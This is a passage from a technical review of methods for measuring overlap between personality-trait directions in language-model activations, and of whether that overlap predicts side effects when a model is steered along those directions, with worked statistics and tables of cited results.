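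The overlap of 0.44 is approximate because the published ratio comes from directions of unequal length, after PCA has subtracted their mean. The subtraction hardly matters, since the mean is 6.8% as long as a typical direction. The unequal lengths could matter more, because a direction twice as long counts four times as much. If the longest directions also overlap the most, the typical overlap is below 0.44.

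When the signs of trait directions are arbitrary, the mean overlap can be close to zero even if the traits overlap completely. For example, if 385 traits all lay on one line, with 193 pointing one way and 192 the other, every pairwise overlap would be 1 or −1, but the mean would be −0.003.

Geng and colleagues subtracted the mean direction from all the trait directions, and the Mantel correlation changed only from 0.7647 to 0.7645. This check adds little to the mean cosine, which already determines the length of the mean vector when the directions are equally long. A mean cosine of 0.003 implies a mean vector about 7% as long as each direction, and subtracting such a short vector could hardly have changed the matrix. In the imaginary example, the traits share everything, yet subtracting the mean would also change almost nothing.

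Removing the first principal component is a stronger test because reversing a trait has little effect on that component. It carries 36.6% of the variance, and without it the Mantel correlation falls to 0.614. The match with human ratings therefore doesn't depend on one shared direction. The overlaps also remain large. The squared variance shares of all the components sum to 1/5.16 = 0.194, and the first contributes 0.366² = 0.134, leaving 0.060 for the rest. The remaining components have a participation ratio of 0.634²/0.060, or about 6.7, which gives a typical overlap of about 0.39.

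Most of the remaining overlap comes from the second component, which explains 22% of the variance. Removing both components would lower the typical overlap to roughly a quarter, but the test can't show whether either one is an artefact. Geng and colleagues interpret the first as intellectual competence and the second as warmth, the two main dimensions in older research on human impressions. Traits that load highly on the first include vague–precise and small-vocabulary–big-vocabulary, which could also describe how the model wrote its answers.

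### Directions from different characters

For each trait, Geng and colleagues ranked the five characters at each pole and built one direction from each pair of characters with the same rank at opposite poles. Directions for the same trait built from different characters had a median similarity of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for directions from different traits.

The gap is smaller than these numbers suggest, because the second median has the same problem with signs as the mean cosine. A fairer comparison uses the typical absolute size. Directions built from one pair of characters are noisier than the full directions, which average over five. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k estimates from the reliability r of one:

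r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

With r = 0.595 and k = 5, the full directions have a reliability of 0.88. The formula also predicts a similarity of 0.71 between one direction and the average of the other four, which is reasonably close to the median of 0.75 and mean of 0.69 that Geng and colleagues report. Dividing the typical overlap of 0.44 by 0.88 removes the effect of noise and gives 0.50. Multiplying that by 0.595 adds back the noise of single-pair directions and gives 0.30.

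The relevant comparison is therefore between an overlap of about 0.6 within a trait and 0.3 between traits. The directions do carry information specific to their trait, but they are much less distinct than the comparison of 0.595 with 0.003 implies. All five directions for a trait also come from the same ten scenarios, so new scenarios would probably lower the within-trait figure.

### Shared evaluative tone

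Geng and colleagues studied one model and used one extraction method, difference of means. They did no steering, so their results can't show that the model uses these directions when it writes, as they acknowledge. The results also don't show whether people and the model agree on personality or only on which traits are good.

People may rate characters they like as kind, honest and clever all at once. The model may also write likeable characters in a warmer or more careful tone. Both matrices would then have positive overlaps between good poles and negative overlaps between good and bad poles. They would correlate highly even if neither contained any more specific structure.

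The traits that match best and worst fit this explanation fairly well. Geng and colleagues find the closest match for empath–psychopath, mad–glad and bitter–sweet, which all have an obviously better end. Coke–Pepsi, Greek–Roman and insider–outsider match poorly, and none of them has an obviously better end. But these three pairs are also vague as descriptions of behaviour, and Geng and colleagues explain the poor matches that way. The second component is evidence against a single good–bad scale, but not against two. The study of human impressions that they cite for comparison described its two axes as social good–bad and intellectual good–bad.

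A simple test would be to point every scale toward its more desirable end before computing the Mantel correlation. Reversing a trait in both matrices leaves the products of corresponding entries unchanged, so it affects the correlation only through the means and the spread around them. For example, if the root-mean-square entry is 0.44 in both matrices and the reversals raise both means from zero to 0.35, the correlation would fall from 0.765 to 0.36. A drop of this size would mean that most of the agreement between the matrices reflected trait desirability. If the correlation stayed near 0.7, the matrices would have to agree on much more than desirability.

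A more direct test would measure tone separately. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) does something similar for a model's judgements. It takes the first principal component of activations on 80 emotionally positive or negative words as a valence axis, then correlates the scores of the same texts on this axis and its judgement axis. For personality, researchers could project such a valence axis out of every trait direction, then recompute the overlaps and the match with human ratings.

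### Shuffled labels

A researcher with only a few traits and no human ratings can still test an overlap, most easily by shuffling the labels. For each question, the researcher randomly chooses whether to swap the trait answer and the contrast answer. They then recompute both trait directions from the shuffled data and take their cosine. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of overlaps that arise by chance from this data, at this layer and token position. This range accounts for the uneven variance that makes 1/√d too low a standard.

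If the real overlap lies inside the range produced by shuffling, the data provide no evidence that the traits overlap, although there may be too few answers to detect an overlap. An overlap outside that range is too large to come from sampling noise, but it could still come entirely from a shared writing style, because shuffling removes that style along with the traits.

Two traits that share a set of neutral answers need a different shuffle, because noise from the shared set can produce an overlap of 0.5 by itself. Shuffling each trait separately would make the noise independent and put the chance level near zero, which is too low. Pooling the neutral answers with both sets of trait answers, then randomly dividing them into three groups, keeps the noise shared and gives the correct chance level, near 0.5.

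Moskvoretskii and colleagues used random and shuffled controls to validate steering effects. Checking overlap requires the same kind of shuffled directions, so a study that already has them would only need to compute their cosines. The Mantel test shuffles the trait names instead, so it tests the pattern of a matrix rather than the size of its entries.

### Split halves and noise correction

The next check is whether a new sample would give the same direction. Researchers can estimate this by splitting the data in half and comparing the directions from each half. For its sentiment directions, *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* averages the cosine between the two directions over 100 splits and keeps all texts on the same topic in the same half. Otherwise the two directions could agree because they reflect the same topics.

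Accurate classification can't replace comparing the directions extracted from two halves of the data. On Yoruba texts, one model's two directions agreed at only 0.10, yet a classifier at the same layer identified the sentiment of 62.5% of messages, better than chance. High agreement also doesn't show that a direction represents the intended concept. In one case, the two directions agreed at 0.94 but had an overlap of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length.

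Disjoint halves are also useful for comparing two traits. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) extracted emotion directions from Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time, using recordings by ten speakers. When both directions came from the same speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions was due to the speakers' voices. When each direction came from a different half of the speakers, the two angry directions had a cosine of 0.65, and angry and surprise had a cosine of 0.60. Sad was much more distinct, as its cosine with itself was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the closest other emotion.

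Noise in two trait directions lowers their measured overlap. Dividing the observed overlap by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two directions, corrects for this. For example, an observed overlap of 0.3 with both reliabilities at 0.6 implies a true overlap of 0.5. The raw overlap between angry and surprise is 0.60, which is close to the highest value such noisy directions could reach. Kuli's figures put the reliability of surprise between about 0.61 and 0.65, so the corrected overlap is between 0.92 and 0.95. Yet a probe at the same layer told the two emotions apart 87.5% of the time, so two traits can be distinguishable at a layer even when difference of means gives them almost the same direction.

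The reliabilities must correspond to the same amount of data as the overlap. If 0.6 is the agreement between two halves of the dataset but the observed overlap of 0.3 comes from the full dataset, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a full-dataset reliability of 2 × 0.6/1.6 = 0.75. The corrected overlap is then 0.3/0.75 = 0.4, rather than the 0.5 obtained by using 0.6 as the reliability.

The correction also assumes that the errors in the two directions are unrelated. The sentiment study compared original texts with versions translated into English and back. All fifteen cosines exceeded the formula's maximum for two directions that differ only by noise, presumably because the translations share the quirks of the original sentences. Directions for two traits could have related errors for the same reason if they are extracted from the same questions or characters.

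The correction is nearly useless when reliability is low. Suppose the observed overlap is 0.05 and both reliabilities are estimated at 0.1 but could be as high as 0.3. The corrected overlap is 0.5 if both are 0.1, but only 0.17 if both are 0.3. A study with this much uncertainty needs more answers.

### New templates

Split halves can't detect a shared component from the prompts, because the same prompts produced both halves. Detecting it requires a second template with different wording, questions and format. Suppose each template adds its own component to every trait, and the two components are perpendicular. If the traits have a true overlap of 0.3 and the template makes up 40% of each direction's squared length, the cosines are:

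| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Same trait, different templates | 0.60 |
| Different traits, same template | 0.58 |
| Different traits, different templates | 0.18 |

A study with one template would report an overlap of 0.58. The true overlap is the third row divided by the first, 0.18/0.60 = 0.30. The second row minus the third, 0.58 − 0.18 = 0.40, is the amount that using the same template adds. Psychologists call this kind of table a multitrait–multimethod matrix and use it to check questionnaires.

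If the directions for two traits overlap about as much across templates as within one, the template isn't the cause. If that overlap disappears across templates while each trait's own directions remain similar, the template caused it. If even the same trait's directions have a cosine near zero across templates, they may not measure the same thing, and neither overlap between traits is worth reporting. A style that accompanies the trait in every template would still affect all three comparisons.

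Braun's seven prompt types already provide the first row for 36 behaviours, and the other two rows would need no new activations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted an "evil" direction from character descriptions, dialogue and narration, and each version could steer text in the other formats. But successful steering is a poor substitute for measuring the cosine, because in the same study, directions from early in training had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final direction and still steered the finished model.

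### Removal of common directions

If every trait shares a component, it is tempting to subtract the average direction and report what remains. With few traits, this produces a new artefact. Take n directions of length 1 that all have the same overlap c. After subtracting their mean, every overlap becomes

−1 / (n − 1),

whatever c was. Five traits that overlap at 0.1 and five that overlap at 0.9 both end up at −0.25. With 385 traits the same formula gives −0.003, which is why centring is harmless in a large set.

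Kuli shows how strong this effect can be. The study covers four emotions, three of which are very similar, and it removed the main direction they share. The overlap between angry and happy then fell from 0.69 to −0.56, close to the −0.5 that the formula gives for three directions. This drop is not evidence that anger and happiness are opposites in the model.

Removing half of the shared direction made steered speech sound angrier, raising an emotion classifier's score from 0.18 to 0.29. Removing all of it lowered the score to 0.02, so the shared direction must have contained some of what made the speech angry, not only contamination.

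A better match with outside data doesn't necessarily justify subtracting the mean. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's representations of demographic groups with survey results. Subtracting the mean raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301, but within the types of group tested separately, such as combinations of age and party, the correlation fell by 0.04 to 0.08. The overall gain came from differences between types, which the study was not meant to measure. A Big Five study could have the same problem, since overlaps with neuroticism form a separate group with mostly negative values.

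It is safer to remove a component that the researcher has measured independently, such as response length or formality, and to report the overlaps before and after. A large drop would show that the overlap depends on that component, but not whether the component is part of the traits.

### A method-by-layer grid

The last check is a grid with extraction methods in the rows and layers in the columns. Each cell holds a trait-by-trait matrix computed from the same answers, and Mantel correlations show which matrices are similar. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *From Associations to Activations* to study the meanings of 5,000 nouns. They extracted each noun's representation in four contexts at every layer of eight models, then correlated the resulting similarity matrices with ones based on the models' word associations.

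For traits, the rows could be difference of means, a probe with a stated penalty, uncentred PCA of the pair differences, and difference of means after whitening. Some rows will often be nearly identical. Henry compared difference of means with PCA of pair differences at 204 combinations of concept, model and layer. The two directions had a cosine of at least 0.99 in 111 cases and below 0.90 in 26. Whitening can matter much more. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a persona direction from a base model and its counterpart from the instruction-tuned version had a cosine of about 0.80 before whitening and 0.31 after.

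A Mantel correlation ignores the size of the overlaps, so each cell also needs a participation ratio or a mean absolute overlap. It needs a reliability as well, which researchers can get by building the matrix from each half of the questions and correlating the two. The comparison between any two cells could then come out in several ways:

| Mantel correlation between cells | Size of the overlaps | Likely meaning |
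|---|---|---|
| High | Similar | The overlaps don't depend on the method or layer |
| High | Different | The ranking of trait pairs is stable, but the size depends on the measurement |
| Low, although each matrix is reliable | Similar or different | The cells respond to different parts of the same answers |
| Low, and the matrices are unreliable | Similar or different | There is too much noise to compare them |

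Frising and Balcells' regression and SVD directions gave opposite results on the same activations. They belong in one of the last two rows of the table, and fitting each method separately to two halves of the study's characters would show which.

A grid of extraction methods and layers is much more informative with a large trait set. The Big Five give only ten pairwise overlaps, whereas the 240 traits that Lu and colleagues extracted with a similar pipeline give 28,680. Even with that many, agreement across the whole grid would not rule out a shared component, because every cell uses the same answers. A strong enough chatty style will appear under every method and at most layers, so the grid should include at least two templates.

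## Whether measured overlap predicts spillover under steering

Two extraction methods can give overlaps of 0.9 and 0.1 for the same pair of traits. To find out which figure to trust, researchers could steer the model toward one trait, measure how much the other changes, and check which overlap predicted that change. No published study appears to have done this for personality traits across several extraction methods, but several have done parts of it.

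### Steering with orthogonalised Big Five directions

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim removed the overlap between Big Five directions and checked whether the spillover disappeared too. They built layer-weighted directions for Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, then steered with six versions of them:

| Version | Change to the directions | Largest remaining cosine in Llama |
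|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | – |
| Soft whitening | Shrinks the overlaps of all five together | 0 |
| Gram–Schmidt | Takes the traits in order and subtracts from each what it shares with earlier ones | 0 |
| Selective | Does the same, but only for overlaps above 0.5 in absolute size | 0.47 |
| Soft projection | Subtracts half the shared part for the same overlaps | 0.53 |
| Symmetric | Moves all five as little as possible until they are perpendicular | 0 |

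The steered models answered interview-style personality questions, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers on all five traits from 1 to 5. An effect is the average rating under positive steering minus the average under negative steering, so it can't exceed 4. Each cell below gives the effect on the target trait, then the largest effect on any other trait. For Llama-3-8B:

| Version | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
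|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.1 / −3.5 | 2.9 / −2.9 | 3.0 / −3.1 | 3.3 / 2.8 | 3.1 / −3.1 |
| Soft whitening | 2.8 / −3.0 | 3.1 / 2.4 | 2.8 / −2.8 | 3.7 / −3.2 | 3.2 / −3.1 |
| Gram–Schmidt | 2.5 / −2.5 | −3.0 / 2.3 | −3.1 / 2.9 | 2.7 / 1.9 | 3.6 / −3.4 |
| Selective | 3.1 / −3.4 | 2.9 / −2.8 | 2.8 / 2.0 | 3.2 / −3.0 | 2.8 / −3.6 |
| Soft projection | 3.0 / −3.4 | 2.9 / −2.8 | 2.6 / −2.4 | 3.2 / 2.6 | 3.1 / −3.2 |
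| Symmetric | 2.9 / −3.0 | 2.9 / 2.6 | 3.0 / −2.5 | 3.7 / −3.1 | 3.2 / −3.1 |

For Ministral-8B:

| Version | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.3 / 3.3 | 2.2 / −2.0 | 3.1 / 3.3 | 2.7 / −3.3 | 0.7 / −1.2 |
| Soft whitening | 3.1 / 2.8 | 2.4 / 2.0 | 3.4 / 2.8 | 2.8 / −2.2 | −0.1 / −1.1 |
| Gram–Schmidt | 2.5 / 2.4 | 2.2 / 2.2 | 3.1 / 2.9 | 2.9 / −2.2 | −1.0 / −1.5 |
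| Selective | 3.3 / 3.3 | 2.2 / 2.0 | 3.6 / 3.2 | 3.3 / −2.9 | −0.2 / −1.2 |
| Soft projection | 3.2 / 3.4 | 2.3 / 2.0 | 3.5 / 3.1 | 3.7 / −3.0 | 0.0 / −1.0 |
| Symmetric | 3.1 / 2.8 | 2.4 / 2.0 | 3.2 / 3.0 | 2.8 / −2.3 | −0.1 / −1.1 |

Making the directions perpendicular barely reduced the spillover. For openness in Llama, the target effect went from 3.1 to 2.9 and the largest off-target effect, on neuroticism, from −3.5 to −3.0. Averaged over the five traits, the largest off-target effect fell from 3.1 to 2.9 in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral. (Ministral hardly responded to the neuroticism direction at all, so its last column says little.)

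The smaller differences in these tables are probably noise. Soft whitening can bring the cosines to zero only if it whitens completely, which would make it the same operation as symmetric whitening. Yet their full results still differ by up to 0.25 in Llama and 0.33 in Ministral.

Gram–Schmidt reversed two of the Llama directions, which Bhandari and colleagues attribute to the order of the traits. But subtracting what a direction shares with earlier ones can't reverse it, since the remainder always has a positive cosine with the original. The software is a more likely cause, because common routines for this decomposition return vectors with arbitrary signs. With the signs restored, Gram–Schmidt looks like the best of the five treatments. Its average off-target effect in Llama is 1.6, compared with 2.2 to 2.3 for the others, and its target effects are about as strong.

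### Fluency and the single judge

Text steered with the modified directions was also less fluent. For openness, the fluency scores under positive and negative steering fell from 5.0 and 3.8 with the original directions to about 4.4 and 2.8 with the last three versions. For extraversion, they fell from 4.9 and 4.3 to 3.8 and 3.6. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that orthogonalising removes shared components that are necessary for fluent text. However, the original scores come from their group's earlier paper, and fluency for openness fell as much under the selective version, which leaves some directions unchanged, as under the symmetric one. Some of the loss may therefore come from a difference between the two experiments.

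If negative steering makes an answer incoherent, a judge may score it lower on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness at once, which would look like spillover. A judge could also rate any pleasant answer highly on every desirable trait. Because GPT-4o-mini is the only judge, these possibilities are hard to distinguish from a real change in several traits. Each average also appears to come from only eight to ten answers, since nearly all the averages are multiples of 1/8, 1/9 or 1/10.

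### Overlap with the original directions

Directions that are perpendicular to one another can still overlap with the directions they replaced. Suppose two traits have original directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with an overlap of 0.6. Steering one unit toward the first trait moves the activation along each original direction as follows:

| Steering vector for the first trait | Along the first | Along the second |
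|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Symmetric version | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Perpendicular to the second original | 0.80 | 0 |

The same happens with five traits. The squared cosines between one symmetric direction and the five originals always add up to 1. The reported "signal retention" in Llama is 0.83 to 0.94. If this is the cosine between each symmetric direction and its own original, the typical cosine with the other four originals is still 0.17 to 0.28. The typical overlap in the group's earlier matrix was 0.42, so the treatment roughly halved the movement along other traits' directions.

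But spillover fell by much less than half, perhaps partly because the steering was strong enough to push ratings close to the ends of the scale, where a weaker push has nearly the same effect. Steering at several strengths would test this.

Spillover after orthogonalisation also still follows the pattern of the original overlaps. Averaging spillover in both directions for each trait pair in the symmetric Llama results gives ten values, which correlate at 0.96 with the ten cosines in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*. Reversing neuroticism lowers the correlation to 0.76, and leaving out the conscientiousness-extraversion pair, the only one with almost no overlap, lowers it further to 0.41. The cosines probably come from another model, so this is only a rough check. But it suggests that the relation the cosines measured remains after orthogonalisation removes the overlap.

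Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, used the stricter correction, which makes each steering vector perpendicular to every other original direction. They steered Llama-3.2-3B toward four values in answers about climate, such as accuracy and social justice. A judge chose whether the steered or the unsteered answer put more emphasis on a value, so 50% means no effect:

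| Directions | Cosines between values | Target value chosen | Other values chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.54 to 0.87 | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| Difference of means, corrected | – | 56.8% | 42.9% |
| Probes | −0.12 to 0.21 | 55.5% | 49.7% |

The correction in the second row made the model emphasise the other values less than it normally does. Pan and colleagues interpret this as the removal of leakage, but the uncorrected directions had no average spillover to remove, since 49.4% is essentially chance. The first and last rows matter more here because their methods had very different overlaps but the same average spillover. However, the target effects were so weak that the test could easily have missed a difference in spillover.

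### Nervousness and carelessness

Feng and colleagues found much less spillover between personality traits than Bhandari and colleagues did. Feng and colleagues' directions for "nervous" and "careless" have a cosine of 0.60. Steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the nervous direction at strength 2 raised its nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 on a 100-point scale. Its carelessness score rose only from 2.8 to 18.2, an increase 18% as large.

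Based on the cosine, we would expect a much larger side effect. If the two directions are about equally long, adding two units of "nervous" also moves the model 1.2 units along "careless". One unit of "careless" alone raised carelessness to 83.8.

The closest comparison in the other study is the effect of neuroticism on conscientiousness. With the symmetric directions in Llama, steering raised neuroticism by 3.25 points and lowered conscientiousness by 2.50, or 77% as much. The two studies used different models and judges, and they also asked the judges different questions. An anxious answer can seem less organised and disciplined without being careless, so a rating of carelessness could stay near zero while a rating of conscientiousness fell. Feng and colleagues also measured upward from the unsteered model, whereas the 77% comes from comparing positive with negative steering.

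In a second test, Feng and colleagues held the outgoing direction at strength 1 and varied the compassionate direction from −1 to 2. At layer 20, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4 and extraversion only from 84.2 to 86.1, with similar results at four neighbouring layers. They take this as proof of causal independence, but the test covers only one pair of traits. Their judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of human experts over 200 answers. They checked only the trait each answer was steered toward, so this doesn't establish how well the judge detects side effects.

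### Detecting a trait and producing it

A direction that detects a trait well may be poor at producing it. *The Steerable Self*, an ICML 2026 paper, compared several ways of steering the Big Five in small Llama models. Adding the difference of means shifted behaviour most consistently toward either end of a trait and raised the judge's scores by about 25% at the best layer. Steering with probe weights had no reliable effect, even though both methods peaked at the same layers. Removing a direction from the activations didn't work reliably either.

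Yap's probes for risk calibration and tool use, both from the same layer, predicted their traits almost equally well (R² of 0.795 and 0.792). Steering along the tool-use direction made the model use more tools, but steering along the risk direction mainly stopped it from acting, with no tool call in 70% of scenarios.

The size of the gap depends partly on the data. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Pan and colleagues also tested, probe and difference-of-means directions for the same value had cosines of 0.01 to 0.09. But the probes were trained to identify questions that involve a value, while the differences of means came from prompts telling the model to emphasise it. When Herbster and colleagues used the same answers for both methods, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.94 to 0.99 in three cases and 0.80 for honesty in Qwen.

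Low overlap between two probes therefore shows that a monitor could distinguish the traits, but it is weak evidence that steering one trait won't change the other, particularly if the probe directions don't work for steering.

### Cosines and side effects for 67 behaviours

A simple approximation explains why the cosine between two trait directions can miss spillover. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses it for SAE features, and it applies equally to traits. For a small push of size α along direction vᵢ,

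change in trait j ≈ α gⱼ · vᵢ,

where gⱼ is the direction in which the score for trait j rises fastest. The cosine between vᵢ and vⱼ is a good guide only if gⱼ and vⱼ point roughly the same way. Suppose v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), while g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0.8, 1). The overlap is zero, yet steering toward the first trait raises the second by 0.8 per unit. Steering toward the second doesn't affect the first.

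Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, using difference-of-means directions for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and empathy, in three models. They steered with each direction at five strengths and had a judge score every answer on all 67 behaviours. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so it cannot predict both effects.

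They then measured how much of the variance in side effects the cosines could predict for behaviours left out of the fit:

| Measure of overlap | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Ordinary cosine, main shared component removed | 6% | 23% | 3% |
| Whitened cosine | 21% | 23% | 17% |
| Whitened cosine, main shared component removed | 1% | 3% | 3% |

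Whitening gives the most consistent results, but even then the cosine explains less than a quarter of the variance in spillover. Most of the cosine's predictive power comes from the main shared component, so removing that component as an artefact may discard the part that predicts behaviour. Cosines between probes did not predict spillover in a subset of 26 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B.

In the Gemma models, comparing the steering direction for one behaviour with the probe for another predicted side effects better than the ordinary cosine did. For new steering directions, its average rank correlation with the measured side effects was 0.29 and 0.34, against 0.15 and 0.14 for the cosine. In Qwen it was slightly worse, at 0.25 against 0.28. Ong and colleagues raised the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.39 by first estimating how later layers would change the steering direction.

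### A test of each method against one spillover matrix

The test still missing for personality traits would use the same answers from one model to compute a trait-by-trait overlap matrix with each extraction method, then correlate each one with the same spillover matrix from that model. Ong and colleagues did much of this for general behaviours, but did not compare PCA or SAE directions.

Five traits would be too few. With 24 traits and the same design of 96 prompts and 20 answers per prompt, the spillover matrix would require about 46,000 steered answers. The overlap matrices require no further generation, so adding another method, layer or token position would take almost no extra compute.

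Measuring spillover by steering with difference-of-means vectors would favour the overlap computed from those same vectors, so the test should also use a spillover matrix from ordinary prompting. The two matrices may disagree. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured spillover among 24 traits without steering activations. The matrices from system prompts and from fine-tuning on example answers had a rank correlation of 0.58, and those from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had a correlation of 0.42.

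Much of the spillover in the fine-tuned models had little to do with the target trait. Predicting that each trait would shift by its average amount across all the other runs gave a correlation of 0.58 with the actual shifts. A steering study needs a similar baseline. Researchers can subtract each trait's average response to all the other directions and also steer with random vectors of the same length.

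Cosine similarity is also limited as a predictor of spillover because it is symmetric, while trait A's effect on trait B can differ from B's effect on A. If these two effects correlate at ρ across pairs, no symmetric measure can correlate with the full spillover matrix above √((1 + ρ)/2). Hunter and colleagues found a ρ of about 0.18 for fine-tuning and 0.56 for reinforcement learning, which would put the limits near 0.77 and 0.88. Noise lowers the limit further, so the study should measure spillover separately on two halves of the questions to estimate that noise.

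All traits should point toward their desirable end before the correlations are computed. Steering strengths should be chosen so that each target trait moves by a similar amount. At least two judges should score the answers, skipping any that give no evidence about the trait being scored, as Hunter and colleagues' judge did. If whitened cosines then correlated with spillover at 0.6 and ordinary cosines at 0.2, that would be a good reason to prefer whitened cosines for predicting side effects in that model.
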